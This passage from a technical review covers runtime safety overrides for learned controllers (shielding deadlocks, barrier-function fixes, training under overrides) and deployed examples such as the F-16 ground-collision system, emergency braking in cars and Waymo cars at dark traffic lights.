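The backup has two parts. A recovery controller, which may be a neural network, brings the robot to a safe resting state, such as standing upright or hovering. A second controller then holds it there. Bastani points out that with the second controller alone, the robot would never move, because the monitor would accept only commands that kept it at rest. With both controllers, a running robot can slow down briefly and resume as soon as the check succeeds.

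The recovery controller heads for a resting state regardless of the task. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure the resulting loss as *recovery regret*. In every state where the monitor overrides the learned controller, they compare two quantities. One is *V*\*, the highest total reward still achievable. The other is *Q*\*, the highest total achievable after first carrying out the backup's command. Recovery regret is the average of

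*V*\* − *Q*\*

over all the states the robot visits, counting zero wherever there is no override. If overrides occur in 10% of the visited states and each costs 2 points, the regret is 0.2. A deadlocked robot may lose only a little at each step, but it keeps losing it.

Their dynamic version keeps the recoverability check and changes what happens when a command fails it. A planner searches for a sequence of commands, *n* steps long, that maximises

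*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*R*ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ*Q*.

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward at step *i*, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and *Q* is the learned controller's estimate of the reward beyond the plan. The plain backup must be able to recover from every state along the plan. The robot carries out the first command, and the monitor then runs the check again. If the planner finds no such plan, the plain backup takes over. The safety proof still applies unchanged because the robot is always in a state that the plain backup can handle.

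The estimate *Q* lets the planner account for distant consequences even when its plan is short. In one illustration, a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, but a puddle lies near the goal on the right, beyond the end of the plan. *Q* is lower on that side, so the planner sends the robot left. A smooth filter can't make this kind of abrupt decision for a stopped robot.

Banerjee and colleagues prove a bound on the regret that shrinks in proportion to γⁿ for a plan of n steps, if the planner has unlimited time to search. With γ = 0.9, a five-step plan reduces the bound to 59% of its starting value, and reducing it to 10% takes 22 steps. The number of possible plans grows much faster than the bound shrinks. With ten options per step, there are 100,000 five-step plans.

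The 2024 experiments covered 13 simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. Some robots could accelerate in any direction, and others steered with two driven wheels. Five tasks had fixed surroundings, and neither method needed any overrides on them after training. The other eight had moving obstacles. In the hardest of these, double-gates+, two thick rotating walls surround the goal, each with one small opening. The table compares the two methods on some of the moving-obstacle tasks.

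| Task | Robot | Overrides per episode, plain | Overrides per episode, dynamic | Return, plain | Return, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-gates+ | Any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Double-gates+ | Two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles | Any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles | Two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Single gate | Any direction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

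Banerjee and colleagues report an average over the eight tasks of 24.7 overrides per episode for the dynamic version and 124.1 for the plain one. But their task-by-task figures average 21.3 and 90.4, which fits the 76% reduction they also report. The benefit varies a lot between tasks. For the task in the fourth row, the difference in overrides is about as large as the spread between seeds, and for the one in the last row, there was almost nothing to improve.

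In double-gates+, when the robot that could accelerate in any direction tried to enter the first opening, the plain method's backup pushed it back outside, and it tried again. By the end of training, most runs still didn't get past the first wall. In many tasks, the plain method's overrides increased during training because the learned controller headed more directly for the goal and ran into the same obstacle more often. The planner moved the robot through the opening instead. But early in training, when *Q* was still inaccurate, one robot spent much of its run trying to cross the second wall, retreated, and got stuck there for a while before getting through.

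The method requires a perfect model of a world without chance events. A real robot would need wider margins, which would bring back some of the needless overrides. Planning also took an average of 0.4 s for each step with an override. At full speed the cart would cover 0.8 m in that time, so its plain backup would have to act first. The code was unoptimised Python on one processor core, and Banerjee and colleagues expect a faster language and more cores to shorten planning considerably. Some search is still needed, because planning only one step ahead didn't work.

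The planner also doesn't guarantee that the robot will reach its goal. It can consider only states that the plain backup can recover from, so a weak backup still rules out some routes. In 2026 arm simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, even a fixed recovery movement more than doubled the number of failed runs that had been salvageable at some point, which supports the general idea.

### Rewriting the filter's optimisation

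For filters that combine a hard safety condition with a soft condition on progress, designers can change the optimisation problem. The original problem minimises the total command plus a penalty for lack of progress, with weight *p*. In open space, keeping the command small may result in too little progress. In one of Tan and Dimarogonas's examples, a constant drift away from the goal balances the weak command, and the robot stops at a distance of √(2/*p*) from the goal. That is 1.4 units if *p* is 1, and 0.14 units if *p* is 100.

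Tan and Dimarogonas start from a controller that already reaches the goal when there are no obstacles, and minimise only the correction to it. A correction of zero then satisfies the progress condition, so the filter changes the command only when the safety condition requires it. This removes every undesired equilibrium in open space, whatever the value of *p*, with no extra assumptions about the robot and no extra computation. At the edge of an obstacle, however, the safety condition can cancel the whole command. In their example, the obstacle is a disc of radius 2 centred 4 units from the goal, and the robot may still get stuck directly behind it, 6 units from the goal.

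In a 2020 paper, Reis and colleagues addressed these boundary points. Their filter measures progress with a goal function whose level curves are ellipses around the goal. The robot gets stuck where the steepest way down this function points straight into the obstacle. They let the filter rotate the ellipses about the goal while the robot moves, and added a third condition that keeps the steepest way down from pointing straight into the obstacle when the robot is near it. The goal remains the lowest point, but the way down now runs partly along the obstacle's surface. In simulation, the robot that had stopped on top of the disc now reached its goal from all the same starting points.

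This doesn't contradict the topological limit, because the command now depends on the stored rotation as well as the robot's position. The proof covers only one convex obstacle and a robot that can move in every direction. The ellipses must not be circles, since rotating a circle changes nothing. Tan and Dimarogonas add that the paper assumes, without proving, that the filter can satisfy all its conditions at once.

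Reis and Aguiar later accepted that some boundary equilibria are unavoidable and aimed to make them repel the robot. For each obstacle, their algorithm finds the smallest change to the goal function that lets the robot slide off every point where it would otherwise get stuck. The filter shifts smoothly to the changed function when that obstacle gets in the way, and back afterwards.

The curvature test from the previous section shows why a modest change can be enough to free a stuck robot. In the 2020 example, the robot got stuck on top of the disc because horizontal errors had a sixfold weight. With any weight below three, the command there would point to a spot more than the disc's radius away, and the robot would slide off.

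In Reis and Aguiar's simulation with three elliptical obstacles, the robot got stuck at one obstacle when it used the original function. With the adapted function, it reached the goal from every starting point they tried. Their method covers certain simple types of robot and obstacles described by quadratic functions, and the robot could still circle forever.

### Sideways nudges, and where to add them

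A simpler remedy is to push the robot sideways when it stops. Suppose 0.1 m/s of sideways motion is added to the learned command of the robot stuck behind the disc of radius 1 m, 3 m from its goal. The filter does not block this motion, because it runs along the surface. The robot is 0.32 m off the centre line after one second and soon slides round the disc. In front of the flat board, the same nudge moves the robot only 0.1 m from the middle before the learned command's pull back toward the middle cancels it. Getting past the end of the board would take a nudge of more than 2 m/s. A small nudge therefore frees a robot from a saddle but not from a trap. It also has to keep the same direction, because random pushes to left and right largely cancel.

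Two robots that meet head-on can instead swap places by each turning to its own right and circling around their midpoint. The distance between them stays constant, so neither robot's safety filter intervenes. With 1 m between their centres, each travels 1.6 m. If one turns right and the other left, they move to the same side and still block each other. The corridor must also be at least as wide as the circle plus one robot.

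These nudges are safe because they change the learned command before the filter checks it. Reis and Aguiar warn about a different remedy, from Li Wang's 2018 thesis on multi-robot coordination, which perturbs the safety conditions. It resolves some deadlocks efficiently, but it can let a robot leave the safe set if the deadlock lies on the boundary. The warning applies to ordinary filters, because every deadlock they create lies on the boundary.

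Suppose a perturbation allows the barrier function *h* to fall 0.05 m/s faster than the normal condition, −α*h*, permits. At the boundary, where *h* should not fall at all, the robot can now move into the forbidden area at 5 cm/s. With α = 1 per second, it can end up almost 5 cm inside. Designers could add 5 cm to the safety margin beforehand, but then the robot would lose that space everywhere.

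### Right of way between robots

Robots that share a crossing or a narrow passage can also avoid deadlock by agreeing on which goes first. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines deadlock as a state in which every robot is stationary, every filtered command is zero, and no robot has cleared the shared region.

If the filters require both robots to be able to stop before the region, both may stop. The paper's safety condition for a pair is weaker. At least one of the two must be farther away than its stopping distance plus a margin. With *h*₁ and *h*₂ measuring how much room each robot has, the condition is

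max(*h*₁, *h*₂) ≥ 0.

One robot can then enter while the other is still able to stop. An ordinary filter can't use this formula directly, because the maximum of *h*₁ and *h*₂ has a kink where they are equal. The formula also doesn't determine which robot should go first when they are equal, but a fixed priority would.

A priority rule works only if the robots agree on which one has priority. If each robot's filter guarantees that it can stop regardless of what the other does, a misunderstanding leads only to another deadlock. If the filters rely on one robot yielding, and each robot expects the other to do so, they can collide. Yielding may also require more than waiting, because in a corridor too narrow for passing, the robot without priority has to reverse to a wider place. A backup that only brakes can't do this, so it also fails SOTER's condition that the backup must lead back to a safer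 region.

### Adjusting the barrier before the robot stops

Another approach changes the filter's parameters while the robot is operating. The 2025 stability analysis by Reis and colleagues describes a method in which a group of neural networks predicts the effects of different settings, including how long the robot would be deadlocked. To minimise that time, the method adjusts how quickly the barrier function may fall.

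Adjusting α can work only if it is done early enough, because changing α doesn't free a robot that is already stuck at the boundary. A different α can change the robot's path to the boundary, and so whether it enters the region from which it would get stuck. The predictions used to choose α must therefore be accurate while the robot is still moving, and the choice should be limited to settings that designers have already shown to be safe.

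The same analysis mentions a more thorough change, which is to map the robot's surroundings into a "ball world" where awkwardly shaped obstacles become balls that move out of the robot's way. The idea resembles Koditschek and Rimon's deformed spaces. Reis and Aguiar caution that the mapping may be hard to compute.

### Asking a person for help

When these remedies fail, the robot can stop and call an operator. It first has to detect that it is stuck, for example because its filter has returned zero for a nonzero command for several seconds. Calling too soon wastes the operator's time. A robot 1 mm off the centre line behind the disc needs about 4 s to slide free unaided, so a 2 s timer would be too short.

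The operator's commands should pass through the same filter as the learned controller's. The operator can then steer around the obstacle or choose a different route without weakening the safety guarantee. If the operator has to switch the filter off, safety depends on how well they can see the scene and on any delay in the connection.

Calling for help also works only if the robot can wait safely until someone responds. A hovering drone, unlike a cart in an empty corridor, can't wait all day. Suppose 20 drones share one operator, each drone calls once an hour at random, and each call takes two minutes on average. The operator is busy two-thirds of the time, and the standard formula for a single queue with variable call lengths gives an average wait of four minutes before help begins. With 27 drones, the average wait rises to 18 minutes.

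Some waits would also be much longer than the average. If a drone can hover for ten minutes and needs the last two to land, it can wait for eight. Even with only 20 drones, about one call in six would go unanswered for longer than that. Waits would be longer still if a single cause, such as a sudden change in the weather, stopped many drones at once. Each drone therefore still needs a backup that can land it without help, and the monitor has to start the landing while enough charge remains.

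## Does training a controller under its override reduce interventions?

The remedies described so far change the monitor, the backup or the filter, and leave the learned controller unchanged. Engineers can also train the controller with the override on, in the hope that it will need fewer overrides later.

Training a controller under its override may or may not reduce interventions. Overrides usually slow a robot down, so a controller that learns from reward may get more reward by staying away from the boundary. But an override also removes the consequences of mistakes. If the cart's monitor always brakes in time, driving at the wall at full speed never causes a crash, and the controller may never learn to brake.

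A controller that depends on its override can be safe as long as the override works. But it loses performance because every approach to a wall ends in a takeover, and the robot loses the added protection of a controller that avoids walls on its own. If the backup responds too late in one takeover out of 10,000, a controller that causes 100 takeovers per run will crash about once in 100 runs, compared with about once in 10,000 runs for a controller that causes one takeover per run.

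### What the learner finds out about an override

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from records of what it commanded, what happened next and the reward it received. When an override replaces the command, engineers must decide what to record. Suppose the cart's controller commands full acceleration, but the monitor brakes and the cart slows safely. The table shows four possible records.

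| What the learner is told | Recorded command | Recorded result | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accelerate | Cart slows safely | Usual reward |
| A penalty | Accelerate | Cart slows safely | Usual reward minus a penalty |
| The corrected command | Brake | Cart slows safely | Usual reward |
| The simulated outcome | Accelerate | Cart can no longer stop in time | Large penalty |

The first record attributes the safe result of braking to the controller's command to accelerate, which encourages the controller to depend on the override. The second adds a penalty that makes the rejected command less attractive. The third is accurate, but it contains no evidence that the controller's own command was bad, and it may teach the controller to imitate the backup. The fourth provides that evidence but requires a model of the robot.

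If the penalty is too small, the controller still benefits from relying on the override, but if the penalty is too large, it may learn to stop well short of the wall. The robot is then just as over-cautious as before, but this no longer appears in the override count.

### The 2022 docking experiments

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested whether controllers come to depend on the override. The study compared 88 set-ups in simulation, trained ten controllers with different random seeds for each, and then tested all 880 with and without the override.

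Each of the four kinds of override either switched to a backup or corrected the command, and used either a precomputed safe set or a simulation of the backup at each check. The controllers learned with either PPO, which uses only runs of the current controller, or SAC, which reuses stored experience and rewards exploration. Some controllers trained under an override with one of the first three records in the table. Others trained without an override, and some of those received a penalty for unsafe states.

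One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The other was to bring a spacecraft from 100–150 m away to within 20 m of its target, at less than 0.2 m/s. The override enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. The table shows the results for PPO with a switching override that simulated its backup controller.

| Task | Penalty for overrides | Success with override | Success without override | Overridden steps per run |
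|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 | 137 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 | 108 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 | 153 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.001 |

In 2D docking, the controllers trained without a penalty usually failed once the override was removed. The penalty reduced the difference between performance with and without the override but didn't eliminate it. In 3D docking, the penalised controllers did as well alone as with the override, and almost never triggered it.

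Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training a controller under an override always risks making it dependent on the override, and that a penalty reduces this risk. Dependence is partly a matter of chance, since it varied with the random seed. Across all the experiments, controllers trained without an override but with a penalty for unsafe states performed most consistently. If training itself has to be safe, the team recommends an override with a penalty, preferably a switching override with a precomputed safe set. They think this type helps learning because it intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the controller explore more.

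### How much of the gap comes from the override?

The override may not have caused all of this apparent dependence. In the same 2D experiment, controllers trained with neither an override nor a penalty for speeding succeeded in 73% of runs with the override and 27% without it. These controllers could not have learned to rely on an override that was absent from their training. They did worse without it because nothing in training had given them a reason to learn the speed limit. Controllers trained without an override but with the penalty succeeded in 91% of runs with the override and 93% without it, and needed less than one overridden step per run.

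The override penalty may also have been too small. It was 0.001 points per step, so 108 overridden steps lowered the score by only about 0.11 points, compared with a reward of 1 point for docking. The penalty for speeding was at least 0.1 points per step. The scores suggest that spacecraft still exceeded the speed limit under the switching override with a precomputed set, so the penalised controllers there also faced this penalty, which was about 100 times larger. Their overridden steps fell from 242 to 1.1 per run. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size for future work.

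Results from only ten seeds can also vary a lot by chance. The set-up with neither an override nor a penalty appears four times in the 2D results for PPO, once alongside each kind of override. Its success rate when tested without an override ranged from 20% to 47%, although the training should have been the same each time. Comparing a controller's results with and without the override is more reliable than comparing set-ups, because both tests used the same controllers.

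Success rates can also fail to show that a controller depends on its override. Controllers trained with the precomputed switching override and no penalty docked in 85% of runs with the override on and 83% with it off, but with it off they broke the speed limit on 155 steps per run.

Recording the corrected command worked badly with PPO. In docking with the precomputed switching overrides, the PPO controllers trained this way never succeeded, and the override acted on almost every step. With SAC, recording the corrected command produced good pendulum controllers that almost never needed an override. The docking results are weak evidence about SAC, because its controllers docked in at most 11% of runs in any set-up.

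Training also can't compensate for a badly designed override. In 3D docking, a correcting filter that simulated its backup intervened at every step. Controllers trained without an override, but with a penalty for speeding, docked in 80% of runs on their own and in 3% with this filter. On their own, they broke the speed limit on only about one step per run, so nearly all of the filter's corrections were apparently unnecessary. Controllers trained under the filter also docked in only 3% of runs.

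### Retraining while the backup is in control

A robot can also learn from its overrides after training has finished. In 2019, Phan and colleagues proposed the Neural Simplex Architecture, which retrains the learned controller during each takeover and then returns control to it. It uses the simulated outcome, the last record in the first table:

1. The trigger fires and the backup takes over. The learned controller continues to propose commands, but they don't reach the motors.
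2. At each step, a simulator predicts what the proposed command, with some random noise added for variety, would have done.
3. The command receives a large penalty if the backup could not have recovered from the result, and the usual reward otherwise.
4. The learning algorithm updates the controller, using these records together with those from the original training.
5. Control returns when the return rule allows it.

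The robot stays safe during retraining because the Simplex proof holds for any learned controller.

Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave about 71,000 updates. They then tested successive versions of the controller without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting points, and ended a run if the trigger fired.

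| Updates during takeovers | Trigger fired | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Overrides occurred in 92% fewer runs, and more runs reached the target. Halfway through, however, more runs ended with the rover safe but short of its target. Continuing the original training for another 3 million samples helped less than the 71,000 updates, probably because the updates focused on situations the rover met. The rover had two advantages that a real robot would not: the obstacles were the same in training and testing, and the simulator predicted its motion exactly.

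Phan and colleagues also compared ways of recording overrides on a simulated pendulum. Controllers that learned from the backup's commands proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 steps on average. Controllers that were penalised for their own rejected commands completed all 1,000 tests of 500 steps. The result was the same with two learning algorithms, and when random safe commands replaced the backup's. But the penalised training runs also ended at the first override, while the others continued. Hamilton and colleagues trained good pendulum controllers with SAC on corrected commands, so learning from the replacement commands does not always fail.

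### What newer experiments show

A controller can also train without its override inside a learned model, where crashes do no harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (February 2026) takes this approach. The override protects the real system, here a simulator, during data collection for the model. The controller then trains in short runs inside the model that start from recorded states. If it becomes unsafe, the run ends and it receives no further reward.

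By the end of training, the protected system had no safety violations in any of the ten tasks, but the controller was still unsafe by itself. One possible reason is that a short practice run leaves little future reward to lose, so the controller may still gain by taking risks.

On the paper's hardest task, a simulated hopping robot, the override intervened at every step, so the test could not show what the controller had learned, as with the docking filter. The robot scored exactly 1,000 points, the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps, so it apparently made no net progress. The paper attributes such limits to the quality of the backup and the size of its verified region.

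*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, May 2026) gives stronger evidence that an override can improve what a controller learns. Its controllers learned to choose both a command and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals save computing and communication, but they give the robot more time to go wrong. If a prediction exceeded a safety threshold, the override substituted a backup command and the shortest interval. The controller lost 100 points for each override.

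The best pendulum controllers updated every 0.397 s on average, close to the maximum of 0.40 s, and triggered the override on only 0.02% of steps. When the team removed both the override and its penalty from training, the average interval fell on all three of their simpler simulated systems:

| System | Average interval with override and penalty | Average interval without either |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
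| Pole on a moving cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

This test removed two things at once, so it can't show which one mattered. When another test replaced the override with an adjustable penalty, the intervals were 21–52% shorter than with the override, and the quadrotor exceeded its safety threshold on 35% of steps. This suggests that the override itself helped, although the penalties were not identical. On a more complex simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, a penalty alone worked as well as the override.

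Haroon and colleagues also fixed the interval at 0.40 s and let the pendulum's controller learn only the command. The override then fired on 80.6% of steps, compared with 0.0% when the controller could also choose the interval. Each override shortened the interval to 0.05 s, so the average interval fell to 0.118 s. The penalty gave the controller a strong incentive to avoid overrides, but it was ineffective because the controller could not react sooner when the pendulum began to fall.

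The 80.6% comes from a single training seed, so it may partly reflect an unlucky run. The same restriction caused no overrides for the pole on a cart and overrides on only 0.8% of steps for the planar quadrotor.

Further training can also make overrides more frequent, as it did under plain model predictive shielding. The low override rates that Haroon and colleagues report are for the version of each controller that earned the most reward per step during training. For the pole on a cart, that version triggered the override on 0.04% of steps, while the version at the end of training triggered it on 11.6%. The results also depended on the learning algorithm. PPO, which had benefited most from an override in the docking experiments, either settled on the shortest interval or repeatedly triggered the override. Haroon and colleagues suggest that algorithms that reuse stored experience learn more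 from rare, large penalties.

### Keeping the override in training or adding it afterwards

If crashes in training are harmless, the docking results favour penalising unsafe states directly during training and adding the override only afterwards. In the interval experiments, however, most controllers did better when they trained with the override. Neither approach is reliably better, so a team with a good simulator should try both.

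A team that trains on a physical robot usually has no such choice, because it needs the override to prevent damage. The evidence then favours recording the controller's own command with a penalty, or with a simulated outcome if a good model is available. The penalty has to outweigh whatever the controller gains by relying on the override. It also helps to include in the controller's input whether an override has just occurred, as Haroon and colleagues did, because otherwise the same input can lead to different results.

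If the override is added after training, the controller has not been trained with takeovers. A filter that intervenes too often can then ruin the performance of a controller that works well alone, as the drop from 80% to 3% in docking shows. The team therefore needs to test the two together, and may need to redesign the override before retraining the controller.

With either approach, researchers should run the same simulated tests on each controller with the override on and off, and repeat them for controllers trained from several random seeds. A large gap in performance shows that the controller depends on the override, but finding out whether training caused that dependence requires a comparison with controllers trained without an override. The tests should count unsafe steps as well as successes, to catch controllers that dock but exceed the speed limit. A controller that passes every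 test without the override still needs it in operation, because training gives no guarantee about situations the tests did not cover.

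## What have deployed cars and aircraft shown?

One of the best-documented overrides in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. It overrides a human pilot rather than a learned controller, and its backup is an automatic pull-up. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) classes the system as runtime assurance and notes that it contains no machine learning.

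The monitor predicts the path the jet would follow if the pull-up began now. If that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain on a stored map, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot gets control back as soon as the jet will clear the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

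### Why preventing collisions came last

The designers' requirements were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. According to Shapiro in *Point of Recovery*, not interfering means that pilots must be able to fly low, fight and keep close formation without the system stepping in.

Because of this ranking, the system is designed not to prevent every crash. It stays off during landing, during aerial refuelling and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a pull-up or switch the system off. For low flying, they can also choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

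Earlier ground-collision warning systems put detection first, and Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings, or turned the systems off, because so many warnings were false. During the F-16 system's development, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. A hypothetical sensitive system that could prevent 98% of crashes would prevent only 49% if half the pilots disabled it, compared with 80% for a less sensitive system that stayed on.

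### How late the pull-up can start

In aviation, an activation that comes too early or isn't needed is called a nuisance. The F-16 team wanted to identify nuisances without guessing what a particular pilot would have done next, so they asked whether an alert pilot would already have pulled up. If so, the override is not a nuisance.

The team measured how early an activation came by the *time available*, which is zero when a pull-up started now would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated the recovery's timing and their anxiety. From these results, the team decided to count an activation as nuisance-free if the time available was less than 1.5 s.

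Take a jet diving at 30° and 200 m/s. If its speed stays constant and the pull begins at full strength with the wings already level, the height it loses is

(*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos θ) / (*n* − 1)],

where *v* is the speed, *g* is gravity, θ is the dive angle and *n* is the strength of the pull in g. At 5g, this comes to about 130 m. The jet descends at 100 m/s, so 1.5 s adds another 150 m. The system therefore has to act between about 280 m and 130 m above the ground. Any earlier is a nuisance, and any later is a crash.

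Recovering from a steeper, faster dive takes much more height. In a 60° dive at 250 m/s, the pull-up alone takes about 750 m, so an activation high above the ground isn't necessarily early. In two saves that Popular Science describes, the system acted at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet (790 and 1,220 m).

### The F-16 record

Air Force tests that ended in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Shapiro. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version, reports that more than eight years after installation, no F-16 with the system had flown into the ground under control.

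This is strong evidence that an override can act very late and still work. It is weaker evidence about needless overrides, because a count of saves doesn't include them. It also provides little evidence about chattering or deadlock, because a pilot who regains consciousness doesn't normally dive at the ground again, whereas a learned controller may repeat the command that caused the override.

### Doing the same with a gentler aircraft

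A fighter's safety system can act so late because its backup maneuver is a hard pull-up. If the jet in the 30° dive could pull only 2g, it would lose about 510 m of altitude instead of 130 m, and the system would have to act much earlier. Autopilots certified for civilian aircraft generally command less than 2g.

In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2024), a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki examine how to certify such a system for small private aeroplanes. Their early flight data suggest that a choice of escape routes can make up for a weak pull-up. A slow aeroplane climbs poorly but turns tightly, so it may be able to turn away from a hillside that it couldn't climb over. The monitor can then wait to take over until only one route remains.

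They separate two kinds of needless override. A *nuisance* activation comes from a system that is working as designed but acts too early. An *erroneous* one comes from a fault, such as a mistake in the terrain map, and could steer a safe aeroplane into danger. Their proposed limits differ accordingly:

| Event | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Nuisance, cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
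| Nuisance, flying continuously at the lowest standard clearance over mountains | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk, en route | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| The same, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |

LeClair and colleagues also propose a *risk ratio*, the risk of a collision when the system is in use divided by the risk when it is not. If a system prevented 90 of 100 collisions but caused 5 new ones, its ratio would be 0.15. Harmless nuisances don't affect this ratio, so they need a separate limit.

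Flight tests can't easily show that a system meets these limits. The team's trial aircraft flew for 61.3 hours with few nuisances. Even with none, the true rate could have been as high as one in 20 hours, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a nuisance. LeClair and colleagues therefore call for large numbers of randomised simulations to estimate failure rates.

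Research on fighter jets is also moving from safety filters that switch controllers to filters that correct the controller's commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions to the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet, and describes switching overrides as disruptive.

### Slowing down before stopping

An aeroplane on the ground can stop, but stopping on a runway puts it in the way of other aircraft. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing demonstration by the manufacturer Collins Aerospace that aimed to avoid unnecessary stops as well as keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway.

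A neural network estimated the position of the centreline from camera images to guide the steering. Three conventional monitors also estimated it, using GPS, image processing and inertial sensors. The system used the most certain of these estimates, so the aircraft could keep moving if it lost one sensor. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data, and the result helped determine when the aircraft could resume normal taxiing.

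The override had three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to rise. Suppose an aircraft taxiing at 10 m/s can brake at 1 m/s² and is heading 3° away from the centreline. It needs 50 m to stop and would drift another 2.6 m sideways while stopping. At 5 m/s, it needs only 12.5 m and would drift 0.65 m. If it has 2 m to spare at the edge, it can continue at 5 m/s but not at 10 m/s.

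The team deliberately used poorly trained networks, including one that was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report how many stops occurred with and without the slow command, so the demonstration shows a way to reduce needless stops but not how many it prevents.

### Needless emergency braking in cars

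Automatic emergency braking overrides a human driver who seems about to hit something. It can also brake for a shadow, a bridge or a car that is turning off the road, and drivers call this phantom braking.

Needless braking is harder to avoid at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows in proportion to speed. Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² and a driver can move it 2 m sideways in one second. At 25 mph, the car needs 8 m to stop and 11 m to swerve, so it is already too late to steer around the obstacle when braking becomes urgent. At 90 mph, it needs 101 m to stop but only 40 m to swerve, so a system that has to prevent the crash by braking alone must act more than a second before an attentive driver would need to start swerving.

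Needless braking mainly endangers the car behind. If a car brakes at 8 m/s² for one second, and the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by 12 m. If the first car brakes at only about 2.5 m/s², a quarter of gravity, the gap shrinks by less than 4 m.

The US standard for emergency braking, FMVSS 127, includes two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes in the road. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The system must add less than 0.25g of braking in each test.

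These tests catch two known causes of false alarms, but they can't measure how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary driving. Suppose the rate is once per 100,000 km and each car covers 20,000 km a year. Each car would brake needlessly about once every five years, but a fleet of 10 million cars would do so 2 million times a year. Because real dangers are rare, most of a system's activations could be needless even at a rate that few owners would notice.

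The standard is not yet compulsory. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, kept September 2029 as the deadline for most manufacturers in its 2024 amendment, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, challenged the rule in court. The case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a summary by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

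In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that the technology had not progressed as much as expected and that carmakers needed time to make it reliable and trusted. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

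Nearly all new cars already have automatic emergency braking, so both sides are discussing how well it must work. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from an insurance industry research institute, reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. If the proposal takes effect, these cars could be on sale for another five years before the false-activation tests become compulsory.

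### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at unlit traffic lights with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of junctions.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why the company's cars were delayed during a power outage. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused a sudden spike in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers, which added to the congestion. According to InsideEVs, human operators had to review each request while the car waited.

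In its account, Waymo doesn't describe these stops as overrides or identify the component that held the cars. The incident is therefore evidence about stopping and asking for help, not about a particular kind of monitor.

### What happens when many cars ask at once

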